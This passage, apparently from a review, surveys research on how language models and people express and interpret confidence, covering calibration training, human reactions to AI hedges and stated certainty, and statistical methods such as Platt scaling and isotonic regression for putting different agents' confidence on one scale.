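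Stated confidence also predicted whether a model would decline to answer. In all four models, combining it with token-based confidence gave better predictions than either measure alone. The two had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at predicting which answers were right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that both are partial readouts of a richer internal state. If so, no single quantity inside the model corresponds to "its confidence", and a hospital that switched from one measure to the other would be getting different information.

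### Rewarding an accurate report

Developers commonly train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule a wild guess costs nothing, and the confidence a model states doesn't affect its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

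p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − q)²

The model gets its highest average score, p², by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. Since p² grows with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Under some other strictly proper scores, a model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Suppose it gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the logarithmic score adds the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it honestly states 50%, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

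Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's calibration error on such questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same (62% and 63%). On six other sets of questions, its calibration error was higher, at 0.21, but still lower than after ordinary training (0.46) or before either kind of training (0.40).

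*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training with rewards can only learn from the confidence ratings a model gives during its attempts. If the model states 95% every time, it never receives the higher reward that 60% would have earned. This may have happened in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which reports lightly tuned attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a similar reward. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%.

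### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

Another method trains a model on examples of the confidence it should have stated. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each training question several times. They measured how often answers were right at each level of agreement among the repeated answers, then trained each model to state that percentage as its confidence. The table shows the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini on questions it had not seen before.

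| Questions | Same type used in training? | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Medicine | No | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | No | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The training removed most of the calibration error on familiar types of question, helped less with medicine and law, and left the model worse calibrated on misconceptions. Agreement among a model's answers may be a poor guide to confidence on misconceptions, since a model that has learned one is likely to repeat it every time. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the question sets, so the gains came from better reporting of confidence rather than better answers.

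The researchers also had the models express confidence by choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Models trained to rate single answers did not reliably get better at these comparisons, and models trained on comparisons did not get better at rating single answers. If both tasks drew on one sense of certainty, training on one should have improved the other. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together did help, lowering its error to 0.15 in both medicine and law. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people's gains from training are similarly narrow.

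Fine-tuning seems to change mainly how a model turns its internal signals into a stated number. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training cut Llama-3-8B's overconfidence from 52 points to under 5. The training mostly sharpened the connection between late activations and stated confidence, so ratings of wrong answers fell sharply while other ratings changed less. Fine-tuning can also make the ratings crude. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the small Gemma model learned to state almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its answers at those levels were correct 22% and 77% of the time.

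### How uneven the transfer can be

In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used Damani and colleagues' reward to train a different 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested it on both mathematics and other subjects. On each set of questions below, the calibration error was all overconfidence, so the model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error.

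| Questions | Share right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard competition mathematics | 89% | 95% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 36% | 68% |
| Programming | 36% | 58% |
| Logic | 50% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science | 38% | 94% |

The model's confidence fell on the harder mathematics and on programming, but not enough to match its accuracy. It was nearly as confident on science questions as on the standard mathematics, where it was right more than twice as often. Someone who had learned to trust the model's high ratings from the mathematics results would have badly overestimated its accuracy on science.

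A model trained with Wang, Zuo and colleagues' own method had a calibration error of 0.10 on the science questions, compared with 0.56 for the model in the table. But they measured its confidence with a probe, so this doesn't show that the model would state its confidence well. Larger models may also apply what they learn in training more widely than these 7-billion-parameter models do. Steyvers and colleagues tested larger models, but not the strongest ones of late 2026.

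### Do language models have degrees of belief?

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. They usually understand it as a mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what researchers mean when they write that a model is 75% confident, whether models have credences, and whether current methods could detect them.

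Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers say they want honest models that report their own confidence, which they distinguish from imitating a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own to report.

They find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe would succeed just as well if the activations reflected a desire that happened to be stronger for true statements, so its success doesn't show that the model has beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees.

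They also find problems with every common way of measuring a model's credences. A stated number is one draw from several that the model might have given. Repeated answers average out this randomness, but their agreement depends on the temperature, a setting with which users make the output more or less random. If a model chooses between two answers and gives "pneumonia" a probability p at the standard temperature of 1, the odds at temperature T become

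(p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/T)

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns a probability of 70% into 84%, and raising it to 2 turns it into 60%. Neither setting changes anything inside the model, so it would be odd to say that the model's belief about the patient had changed. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, avoids the distortion, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should then equal a credence.

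Token probabilities are hard to convert into a credence, or degree of belief in a claim, because they apply to individual words. When asked whether the patient has pneumonia, a model might give 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", with no obvious rule for combining the two into one credence. Rewording the question can change both numbers.

One reply to these doubts is functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. A functionalist would look for a state that responds to evidence and guides behavior as human confidence does. The experiments on declining to answer, which came after Keeling and Street's paper, provide some evidence of such a state, because confidence measured in one round predicted what models did in another. But a single human credence is supposed to guide many different actions. In these models, stated confidence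 is only weakly linked to token-based confidence, and training on ratings did not carry over to comparisons. This suggests that the models have several partial substitutes for a credence instead of a single one.

Under de Finetti's definition, a model's betting prices would be its degrees of belief if they were consistent, so nobody would need to look inside the model. Keeling and Street reply that researchers don't have this definition in mind, because researchers cite stated numbers and token probabilities as evidence rather than the model's choices.

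Others hold that the source of a statement matters as well as its role. We usually take a doctor's "80%" as evidence of how sure she is because we assume that her confidence caused her to say it. A model has learned to write such phrases from text by people reporting their own confidence, so it could produce "80%" without any similar state causing it to do so. This is why Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports as evidence that models have credences, although they allow that such reports might count under the right circumstances.

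### When the source matters

A hospital that pools opinions on familiar cases can ignore this dispute. Suppose models M and N have each diagnosed 1,000 adults with 80% confidence, and each was right 800 times. M's rating depends on activations that track how clear the image is. N's rating reflects only a learned accuracy rate of about 80% for its diagnoses at this hospital. As long as the hospital sees the same mix of adults, it should give the two ratings the same weight, whether or not either model has beliefs.

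Now the hospital starts using both models in the children's ward. The adults' images were all clear, but half of the children's are blurred, and both models are right about 80% of the clear images and 50% of the blurred ones. M states 80% for the clear images and 50% for the blurred ones, so when it states 80%, it is still right 80% of the time. N states 80% for every image but is right only 65% of the time. The hospital couldn't have predicted this difference from the adult records alone, but it could have if it had known what each model's rating depends on.

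The important difference is in the information a confidence rating depends on, whether neurons or computer chips process it. A functionalist can accept this, because M's and N's ratings play different roles even though their records on adults are identical. A human's rating is not automatically safer than a model's. A doctor who relies on how easily a diagnosis comes to mind may be confidently wrong about a rare disease that resembles a common one, while a model that responds to an unusual feature of the image lowers its confidence.

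Even when we know what a rating depends on, we still need to test it on the new cases. M's activations might reflect blur in adults' images but not in children's, and M would then fail in the same way as N. Wang, Zuo and colleagues note that probes of internal activations also often work best on the kind of question used to train them.

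## How do people take confidence stated by an AI?

A patient who asks a chatbot about her cough can't see what the chatbot's confidence depends on. She usually gets a fluent answer with no number, and has to judge from the wording how likely it is to be right. When the chatbot does state a number, she may give it more or less weight than she would give the same number from a doctor.

### What people infer from an explanation

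*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The participants never saw the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

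In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it. People's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right were worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and were mostly too high on the exam questions. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not people thought they knew the topic well.

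The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. To cover the whole range of internal confidence, the researchers included more doubtful answers than a random sample would contain, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they usually do would have overestimated them. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because people saw plenty of right and wrong answers and could barely tell them apart. All three models are now old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current chatbots.

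### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 other people explanations that varied in wording and length. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People's estimates fell as the wording went from "sure" to "somewhat sure" to "not sure". They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that explanations raised people's confidence, but people got no more questions right than when they saw only the AI's answer. A chatbot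 that writes three paragraphs about pneumonia may therefore seem surer than one that writes a sentence, even if both are equally likely to be right.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Each participant had seen a random wording for each question, so the researchers kept only the estimates where the two matched, such as "not sure" when internal confidence was low. This narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap for all three models. Some improvement was expected, because people's estimates follow the wording and the selected wording follows the model's confidence. But nobody in the experiment used a model that hedged reliably, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

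Honest wording didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to know or find the right one. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people got 51% right with the model's help, and the model got 52% right. When people overruled either model on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

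### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

People can look things up when a chatbot sounds doubtful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

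| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not significant. But the two groups with hedges did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, so the results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". Within each group, agreement fell more between unhedged and hedged answers with the impersonal hedge (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with the first-person hedge (from 79.5% to 73.4%). People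 wanted to use the system less when the hedges were first-person than when they were impersonal.

The gain in accuracy depends on the design of the test. The AI was right on only four of the eight questions, so trusting it less could help on as many questions as it could hurt. The researchers also added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

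There seems to be no direct replication with newer chatbots, though later work suggests that the form of the warning matters. Kim's participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. By contrast, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less when shown uncertainty about the relations within an answer. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors.

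### How readers of seven languages hear a hedge

English speakers disagree about what probability "likely" stands for, and translation adds another source of difference. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with many different hedges in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each of 80 answers per language. Averaged over the 80 answers, the range was 39–61% in English, 47–69% in Italian and 34–60% in Japanese.

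The differences were largest at the ends of the scale. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest hedges higher than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident phrases lower. An Italian patient might therefore find a chatbot's "I really don't know, but perhaps" more encouraging than an English patient would.

These comparisons are tentative because only seven to ten people rated the hedges in each language. The model also wrote the hedges separately in each language, so the Italian ones may have been stronger than the English ones. To remove careless raters, the researchers excluded people who gave high numbers to very weak hedges or low numbers to very strong ones. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and none of the English speakers, but some of those three may have read carefully and understood the phrases differently.

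Terranova and colleagues also compared perceived confidence with the percentages models state and with their internal signals, using 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A program estimated how people would read each new hedge from the ratings of similar hedges. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, hedges as people would read them, and finally stated percentages. For these models, hedges would on average have misled readers less than percentages. When the models had no options to choose from, hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but both had calibration errors of about 0.5, too large for either to be much use.

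### The same advice from a person and from an AI

A researcher could test whether the source changes how people interpret stated confidence by showing one group "I'm 80% sure it's pneumonia" from a doctor and another group the same sentence from an AI, then asking both how likely pneumonia is. Nobody seems to have published exactly this experiment.

The study closest to this question, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), recruited over 1,100 people online. Participants answered questions by moving a slider between two options, such as "Definitely Renaissance" and "Definitely Baroque" for a painting. They then saw advice as a position on the same slider, which showed both the adviser's answer and how sure the adviser was. They could then move their own slider. Half were told that the advice came from a person and half that it came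 from an AI. The advice was identical, and both groups were told it was 80% accurate.

| Task | Expected to do better | Moved their slider after "human" advice | Moved their slider after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photo | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income from personal details | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | Average person | 39.8% | 34.0% |

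People responded more often to advice from whichever source they expected to be better at the task. To see how far they moved, the researchers calculated the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who starts at 60, sees advice of 90 and ends at 75 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Among people who changed their answers, the weights did not differ significantly between human and AI advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice, and that the source affects this decision but not how far they then move. The claim about how far they move is less certain, because the people who responded to AI advice may differ from those who responded to human advice.

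In a further test, 37 dermatologists judged from photos whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They adjusted their answers on a slider in 29.8% of cases after advice labeled "human" and 29.7% after advice labeled "AI", and their accuracy rose by about 6 points either way. The label may not have mattered to the doctors, but the group was small, and the human adviser was an anonymous stranger, whereas doctors usually know the colleague they consult. These experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

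More recent experiments show that a label can change how confident an agent seems. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. The agent's choices and response times followed the same rules whether it was labelled a "person" or a "computer algorithm", but participants rated the person's confidence at 48 on average and the algorithm's at 57. The gap was smaller when the agents chose the more populous of two countries (59 and 63), and there was no significant difference overall when they judged emotions in faces.

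To test whether beliefs about accuracy cause the effect, Colombatto and Fleming showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then became equally accurate, but people still rated the one with the better record as more confident (59 versus 55). In all these experiments, people had to guess the agent's confidence from its behavior. If the agent had stated "80%", they would have had less to guess, though they could still have doubted whether that confidence was justified.

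Labelling something as AI-written doesn't always raise people's trust in it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged whether comments contained faulty reasoning, and rated their trust in the comments at 3.69 on average when they were labelled as human and 2.88 when they were labelled as AI. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated AI-written advice higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. Neither experiment varied stated confidence, but together with the sarcasm result they make it unlikely that people would always trust an AI's stated 80% confidence more than a person's, or always trust it less.

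Listeners are right to discount the confidence of a model with a poor record, such as model Y. But they often rely on a general belief about what computers are good at, which may be wrong for the model they are using.

### When the AI's confidence rubs off

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own answers. Some of this is reasonable, since people should be more confident when a good adviser agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

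*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a less reasonable effect, a shift in people's confidence even before they see the AI's answer to a question. In the study, 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

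The experiment had six groups. The AI was an adviser, an equal partner whose answer counted if it was more confident than the person, or the decision-maker while the person looked on. For each of these roles, half of the participants learned after every question whether the answers were right.

People's average confidence moved towards the AI's during the joint work and stayed closer to it afterwards. The table shows how much the gap shrank compared with the first stage, in standard deviations.

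| Participants | While working with the AI | Alone again afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The AI's role made no significant difference, so merely watching the AI seems to have been enough to cause the shift. The shift of 0.42 standard deviations was probably small in percentage points. When the AI was an adviser, the gap had a standard deviation of 5.2 points during the joint work, which would make the shift about 2 points.

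The AI's confidence matched its own accuracy well, but people got only about 64% of the questions right without its help. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer significant in the later stages. The initial correlation was so weak that chance may explain some of the decline.

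The main weakness is that no group worked without an AI throughout, so people might have become more confident through practice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who saw no AI advice also became more confident, especially if they had chosen to decline it. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence can't explain. The effect is plausible because human partners also drift towards each other's confidence, but its size is uncertain without a comparison group.

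### Why the doctor's number stops being independent

Suppose a hospital has established that a doctor is right 80% of the time when she says she is 80% confident. She then works for a year beside a model that is usually about 90% confident, and her own ratings drift up by 5 points while her diagnoses stay the same. She now says 80% for cases she would once have rated 75%, and if she was well calibrated before, she is right in about 75% of them. The hospital's old record now overstates how often she is right when she says 80%. If the hospital compares average confidence, she and the model will also seem to agree more than they used to, although neither has learned anything about diagnosis from the other.

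A more direct problem arises if the hospital records the doctor's confidence after she has seen the model's. When the AI was an adviser in Li and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's for their first answers and 3.0 points away for their final ones. If the model gives 90% and the doctor then raises her own rating from 70% to 85%, part of her 85% comes from the model's rating. A hospital that treats the two ratings as independent counts the model's evidence twice.

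The hospital can avoid the double counting by recording the doctor's answer and confidence before she sees the model's. This won't prevent the slower drift, since Li and colleagues' participants drifted even though they gave their own ratings first. Telling doctors promptly which of their diagnoses were right may reduce the drift, and the hospital can check for it by measuring their hit rates again after they have worked with the model for a while.

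## Can different agents' confidence be put on one scale?

If a hospital records a doctor's confidence before she sees the model's, it has two separate ratings, but her 70 may deserve as much trust as the model's 90. To weigh the ratings fairly, the hospital has to convert both to a common scale. Most ways of doing this require a record of which answers were right.

### Converting through hit rates

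Suppose the doctor and the model have both diagnosed old cases with known answers. At three levels of confidence, their records are as follows:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Right answers | Hit rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70 | 60 of 80 | 75% | ±9 points |
| Model | 90 | 45 of 60 | 75% | ±11 points |
| Model | 95 | 85 of 100 | 85% | ±7 points |

The doctor's 70 and the model's 90 both convert to 75%, so the hospital should give them the same weight. Someone who compared the raw numbers would think the model's 90 was 20 points better than the doctor's 70, although answers given at those two ratings have been right equally often. The model's 95 converts to 85%.

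The margins come from the usual formula for a proportion, where h is the hit rate and n is the number of answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(h(1 − h) ÷ n)

The match between the doctor's 70 and the model's 90 is only approximate because there are so few answers. Their true hit rates could differ by about 14 points in either direction. We can't even tell whether the model's 95 is more reliable than its 90, because the observed difference is 10 points and the margin of error is 13.

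The hospital would need about 540 answers given with the same stated confidence to measure an 85% hit rate to within 3 points, and about 800 to measure a 75% hit rate as precisely. If the doctor says 70 twice every working day, she would need more than a year and a half to give 800 such answers.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) gave eleven small open models 200 practice questions from each of two sets, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. Shen tested whether these smaller samples were enough to find a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, at most 20% of a model's answers would be wrong. They were enough for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set. No combination had a threshold for a 10% limit, even though one model got 92% of the science questions right.

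### Standardising each agent's scores

The easiest method doesn't require knowing which answers were correct. It expresses each rating as a distance from the agent's own average, measured in that agent's standard deviations, as Soiffer and colleagues did with token probabilities. If the doctor's ratings average 65 with a standard deviation of 10, her 75 becomes +1. If the model's ratings average 90 with a standard deviation of 4, its 94 also becomes +1, so the two ratings are treated as equal. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* describes a simpler version called ipsatizing, which subtracts a person's average but doesn't adjust the spread.

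Standardising confidence ratings assumes that agents' averages and spreads differ only because of habit. Suppose a specialist averages 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time, while a student averages 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are well calibrated, but standardising converts both averages to zero, which erases a real difference in ability. If the specialist were right only 60% of the time, standardising would correctly remove a habit of giving high numbers. The ratings are identical in both cases, so you need an answer key to tell them apart.

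Survey researchers have the same problem with people who give high or low ratings to everything. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* does not subtract each person's average rating, partly because earlier work had found that this average was related to well-being and so reflected more than a rating habit. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* warns that standardising can also exaggerate the true range of what researchers want to measure. After standardising, a model whose confidence varies between 94 and 95 for no good reason would have the same spread as a doctor whose 60s and 90s reflect real differences between patients.

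### Platt scaling

Platt scaling uses known answers to fit a smooth curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right. It first turns a confidence c into log-odds,

L = ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

then applies a straight line and turns the result back into a probability:

converted confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aL + b))

A computer finds the slope a and shift b that best fit the agent's record. For the model's two levels in the example, a is 0.85 and b is −0.77. The curve then gives 75% for a stated 90 and 85% for a stated 95, which matches the model's record. It also gives estimates for levels the model never used, such as 60% for a stated 80 and 96% for a stated 99.

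These extra values are accurate only to the extent that the log-odds follow a straight line. The log-odds are also infinite at 100%, so users must first replace 100 with a slightly lower number. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists two further conditions. Higher confidence must already go with higher accuracy, and new questions must resemble the ones used to fit the curve.

A simpler version, temperature scaling, leaves out the shift b. It can move confidence towards 50% but never past it, so it can't correct a model that always states more than 50% and is usually wrong. In Shen's tests, the small model Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right and had a calibration error of 0.69. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.26, and Platt scaling to 0.03.

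### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence never means a lower hit rate. It starts with the hit rate at each level and looks for neighbouring levels in the wrong order. When it finds a pair, it merges them and gives both their combined hit rate, and it repeats this until the hit rates never fall. Suppose the model also used 80 and 85:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Hit rate | Converted confidence |
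|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 64% |
| 85 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 64% |
| 90 | 45 of 60 | 75% | 75% |
| 95 | 85 of 100 | 85% | 85% |

The model was right less often when it stated 85% confidence than when it stated 80%, so the method merges the two levels. Together they have 32 right answers out of 50, or 64%.

This flexibility makes the method sensitive to small samples. If the model states 99 once and is right, isotonic regression converts 99 to 100%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) notes that its version of isotonic regression has no minimum group size, whereas its simpler method of sorting answers into bins requires at least ten answers per bin. Isotonic regression also loses distinctions when it merges confidence levels. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 levels to five, and sometimes to one, while Platt scaling kept them all.

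The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually matters less than having known answers to fit them to. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression improved the calibration of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and question set. In one combination, the error fell from 0.55 to 0.02. The two that did not improve were already well calibrated.

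Large improvements like this don't require hundreds of answers at every confidence level. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 examples were enough to improve a Llama model's token-based confidence substantially on mathematics problems. Fifty answers can reveal a large overall bias, though not the exact hit rate at each level. The paper also found that harder problems required fewer examples. On easy problems, a small sample contains few mistakes, so it gives little idea of how often a confident answer is wrong.

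### Thresholds on a hidden scale

People often rate their confidence in words, while a computer program gives a probability. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method for converting between the two. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". The networks gave a probability for every category, while people chose one category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

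The method assumes that people, like networks, have a score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. We can see only the networks' scores. A person usually picks the category with the highest score, and two thresholds on the hidden scale determine whether they report low, medium or high confidence. A computer uses pictures with known answers to estimate the thresholds, how well people and networks each separate right categories from wrong ones, and how closely their scores are correlated.

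Suppose two doctors' chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Doctor A says "high" for the top 40% of her cases, so her threshold is 80% and her "high" answers are right 90% of the time on average. Doctor B says "high" for only the top 20% of his, so his threshold is 90% and his "high" answers are right 95% of the time on average. If a hospital uses a separate threshold for each doctor, it can interpret "high" differently depending on who said it.

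However, Steyvers and colleagues had too few answers from each person to fit individual thresholds, so they fitted one set for everyone. They note that the method could be extended to allow for individual differences. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) made a similar compromise in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used isotonic regression, fitted to 634 questions, to convert both people's and GPT-5-mini's confidence, but all the human participants shared one conversion.

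Converting everyone's stated confidence in the same way can give results that are correct on average but wrong for each person. When Ana and Ben, the two test-takers with opposite habits, say 80%, Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. If they say it equally often, a shared conversion changes both statements to 75%, which is 15 points too low for Ana and 15 too high for Ben. Standardising each person's ratings first would make them agree, but only because Ana and Ben have equal ability in this example.

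### What conversion can't repair

If a model gives the same number to two answers, no formula applied to that number can tell them apart. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three sets of two-answer questions. In each of the 25 combinations of model and question set, the model used between one and 13 distinct confidence levels. Suppose a hospital wants a doctor to check the 30% of diagnoses the model is least sure about, but the model states 85 for 20% of cases and 95 for the rest. The hospital can send the doctor 20% of the cases or all of them, and converting 85 and 95 to other numbers won't change that.

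A conversion that preserves the order of an agent's ratings does not change the agent's AUROC. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The best conversion for such a model would replace nearly every rating with 89%.

Some models have both problems. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, which came from the 3% to 13% of replies with confidence below the top of the scale. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven companies score texts for qualities such as political risk, and about 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. A model's confidence was almost unrelated to how far its score was from the seven models' consensus (a correlation of −0.08), though a model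 that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily wrong.

Conversion can, however, change the order of answers from different agents. In the worked example, the model's 90 ranks above the doctor's 70 before conversion and equal to it afterwards. Conversion can therefore help a hospital choose between agents even though neither agent gets better at recognizing its own mistakes.

### When the questions change

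A conversion fitted to one kind of question can fail badly on another. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found that the best temperature was 0.97 for the science questions and 8.94 for the misconception questions. At these temperatures, a stated 95% stays at 95% on the science questions but becomes 58% on the misconception questions.

Shen also took thresholds that had kept errors below 20% on science practice questions and applied them to the misconceptions. All five models tested had error rates above 20%. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on about half of the answers that met its threshold for answering by itself.

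Ma and colleagues fitted conversions on one set of mathematics problems and applied them to another. They did the same between two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They converted token probabilities, but conversions of stated confidence could fail in the same way. The table shows some of their results for isotonic regression.

| Conversion fitted to | Used for | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
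|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier problems | Llama, harder problems | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama, harder problems | Llama, easier problems | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Llama, easier problems | Qwen, easier problems | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Llama, easier problems | 0.17 | 0.62 |

A conversion fitted to Llama's own answers on the same kind of problem reduced the error to about 0.06 for both the harder and the easier problems. Llama got 35% of the harder problems right and 82% of the easier ones, so a conversion fitted to the harder problems made its confidence far too low on the easier ones. Using the conversion taken from Qwen was much worse than using none.

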